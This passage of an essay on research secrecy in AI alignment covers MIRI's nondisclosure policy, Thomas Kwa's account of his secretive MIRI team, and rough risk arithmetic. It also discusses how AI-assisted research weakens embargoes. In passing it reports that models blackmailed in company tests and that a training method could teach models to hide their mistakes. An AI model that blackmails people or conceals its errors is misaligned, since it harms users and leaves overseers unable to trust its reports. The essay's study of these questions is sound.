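Two years after MIRI adopted its policy, Soares reported in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the main research the policy protected had "largely failed". He was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and did not mention secrecy as a cause. Most ambitious research fails, so this failure is not proof against secrecy. But because outsiders could not examine the work, they could not find a flaw in the theory early or learn afterwards which approaches had failed.

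A later project gives better evidence. Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, on a small team of junior researchers whom Soares advised. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a published conversation, he says that Soares kept most of his detailed thinking even from the team, because it was close to insights about capabilities. The team needed Soares's approval to pass on what he did tell them. Because they were there to absorb his way of thinking, they could not easily separate his ideas from their own. Disclosing anything would have required a long conversation about where each thought came from, so in practice they shared very little.

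When the team finally talked to an outside researcher, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner if he had known about them. Kwa concluded that the team had been too cautious, though he blames the disappointing results mainly on inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and poor communication. Still, secrecy deprived the team of criticism, as Soares had predicted in 2018. The policy was also meant to let colleagues talk freely in private and worry about hazards only before a wider release, but this team worried about hazards in private discussions too.

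In the comments on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa roughly estimated a 15 per cent chance that Soares's way of thinking would help capabilities research. If it would, he thought it had a 15 per cent chance of spreading if the team was careful and 50 per cent if they talked to many people without publishing. The overall risk was therefore about 2 per cent with caution and 7.5 per cent without, so talking added a little over five percentage points. Kwa had earlier thought the ideas three times as likely to be useful, which would make the increase about 16 points. Either increase is large enough to take seriously if the ideas would have sped up AI a great deal. But the team's own chance of a breakthrough was also low, and criticism might have raised that chance or ended the project sooner.

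Soares replied that he was far from confident that any of his ideas would work, since most ideas don't. He added that under the agreement he had made, the team was supposed to follow the judgement of Vivek Hebbar, one of its members, and that he had tried to tell them so. If he is right, the researchers were following a stricter rule than anybody had set. People who fear a disaster tend to stay silent when they are unsure what a confidentiality rule allows, so such rules need to state what people may say as well as what they may not. Conjecture's rules did this by requiring each secret project to list the facts that its members could mention to a wider group.

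A participant in the discussion of Kwa's experience had heard that MIRI's rules were "fairly paralyzing for some people". *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, an October 2023 essay with a sarcastic title, complains that alignment researchers in general had become afraid to do anything that might bring AGI sooner. Such accounts come from people with a grievance, and nobody has measured how much good research went undone.

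In 2023 MIRI itself began to put policy and public communication ahead of research, hoping for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It had lost hope that technical work would succeed in time, and the public had been more receptive than it expected. It now regards candor as a good default, at least about the danger. The old secrecy policy still has effects. When MIRI later asked for donations, somebody wanted a list of what it had produced, since so much of it was secret. An employee answered that people overestimated how much MIRI had withheld for fear of speeding up AI, and that it had other reasons for not publishing full lists.

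### When AI systems do part of the research

AI companies now publish a lot about how their own models go wrong. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic released its experiments on documents about cheating and its explanation of the blackmail in its tests, and OpenAI released a study that reused another team's texts about misbehaving AIs. Other developers can use such work to avoid the same faults, and it gives little help to anyone who wants a more powerful model. The same two companies withheld their methods for breaking widely used cryptography, because attackers could use them at once while defenders need time to change their systems. Applying Shevlane and Dafoe's questions would lead to roughly the same division between what to publish and what to withhold. But outsiders see only what the companies release, so they cannot tell how much other safety research is withheld or whether the reasons are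 commercial.

AI systems also do a growing share of AI research, which affects how much one person can achieve by staying silent. This effect appeared first in computer security, where programmers usually keep a new flaw under embargo, so that only the people who can repair it know about it until a patch is ready. In May 2026, on a mailing list archived by Openwall (2026), one programmer argued that any flaw found with a language model should be treated as already public, because someone else who asks a similar question will get a similar answer. Another had nearly given up embargoes. He releases repairs immediately and leaves unnecessary details out of the accompanying notes.

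If the same is true of ideas in AI research, most of them are less rare than they were. Secrecy may then not be worth the trouble, even if publication would still do more harm than good. Suppose that publishing an idea would do 100 units of harm and 60 of good if nobody else found it, a net harm of 40, and that keeping it secret loses 10 units to meetings, delays and missed criticism. If there is a 50 per cent chance that others will publish it soon, withholding is worth 0.5 × 40 − 10 = +10. If that chance is 90 per cent, withholding is worth 0.1 × 40 − 10 = −6, and the researcher should publish.

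Automation may also make publishing riskier. Beren's reassurance rests partly on how much work it takes to turn a clever idea into a working system, and on how few ideas turn out to work. A company with thousands of AI agents can try out a vague suggestion in days, so a hint that was once useless to nearly everyone may now be useful. The programmer's argument also applies only to people who ask a similar question. Where AI can supply answers, knowing what to ask may be the rare and valuable part, and a short post can reveal it. Publishing an ordinary improvement to a known method therefore probably matters less than it did in 2018, but pointing to a neglected direction may matter as much or more. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

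Automation makes it easier to find out how dangerous an idea is. Beren observed that alignment researchers rarely test the ideas they hide, because a proper experiment is slow and fiddly. An AI agent can now search the literature and run a small version of the experiment for them. Using a company's online service for this reveals the idea to that company, so a very alarming idea calls for a model that runs on the researcher's own computers.

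### Where the worst-case rule would stop safety research

Soares described many alignment insights as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless". No one can prove that an idea is harmless when its consequences may take five or ten years to appear, so someone who strictly followed the worst-case rule would never publish anything substantial about how AI systems work or how to control them. Even MIRI's policy, by one account, allowed work to be published without any fuss if everyone involved thought it should obviously be public.

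The rule would also stop safety researchers from publishing, because only researchers who worry about catastrophe would obey it. In the example field, public progress on safety would fall from 10 units a year towards zero, while progress on capabilities would stay close to 100. Safety researchers could continue in private, but their results would protect nobody until they reached the people who build powerful AI, who work at several competing companies in more than one country.

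One condition for withholding a result because of the worst that publishing it could do is that withholding it doesn't risk a catastrophe for which the evidence is equally good. Most safety results don't meet this condition. For example, if a team finds that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes, the developers who use the method need to know. The team can say who would act on the warning and what they would do, but it often can't say as much about how the finding would speed up AI.

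The training technique that Beren would keep secret is at the other extreme. There is a clear way it could cause harm, it would spread to every laboratory, and it has no safety benefit that slower training would lack. The worst-case rule leads to the right decision here, which is to withhold the technique, but the ratio leads to the same decision.

The rule is most useful before anyone has assessed the idea. A researcher who notices on Monday that a safety method also makes training cheaper loses little by telling only one colleague until Friday. Conjecture's separate secret project does the same on a larger scale, provided someone sets a date for its decision. For research that will probably fail, Kwa instead suggested working in public first and going private once the results become impressive. That would have suited his team, which needed criticism far more than secrecy, but it wouldn't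 work for a short idea that is dangerous as soon as someone states it, because people would have read it before the results looked impressive.
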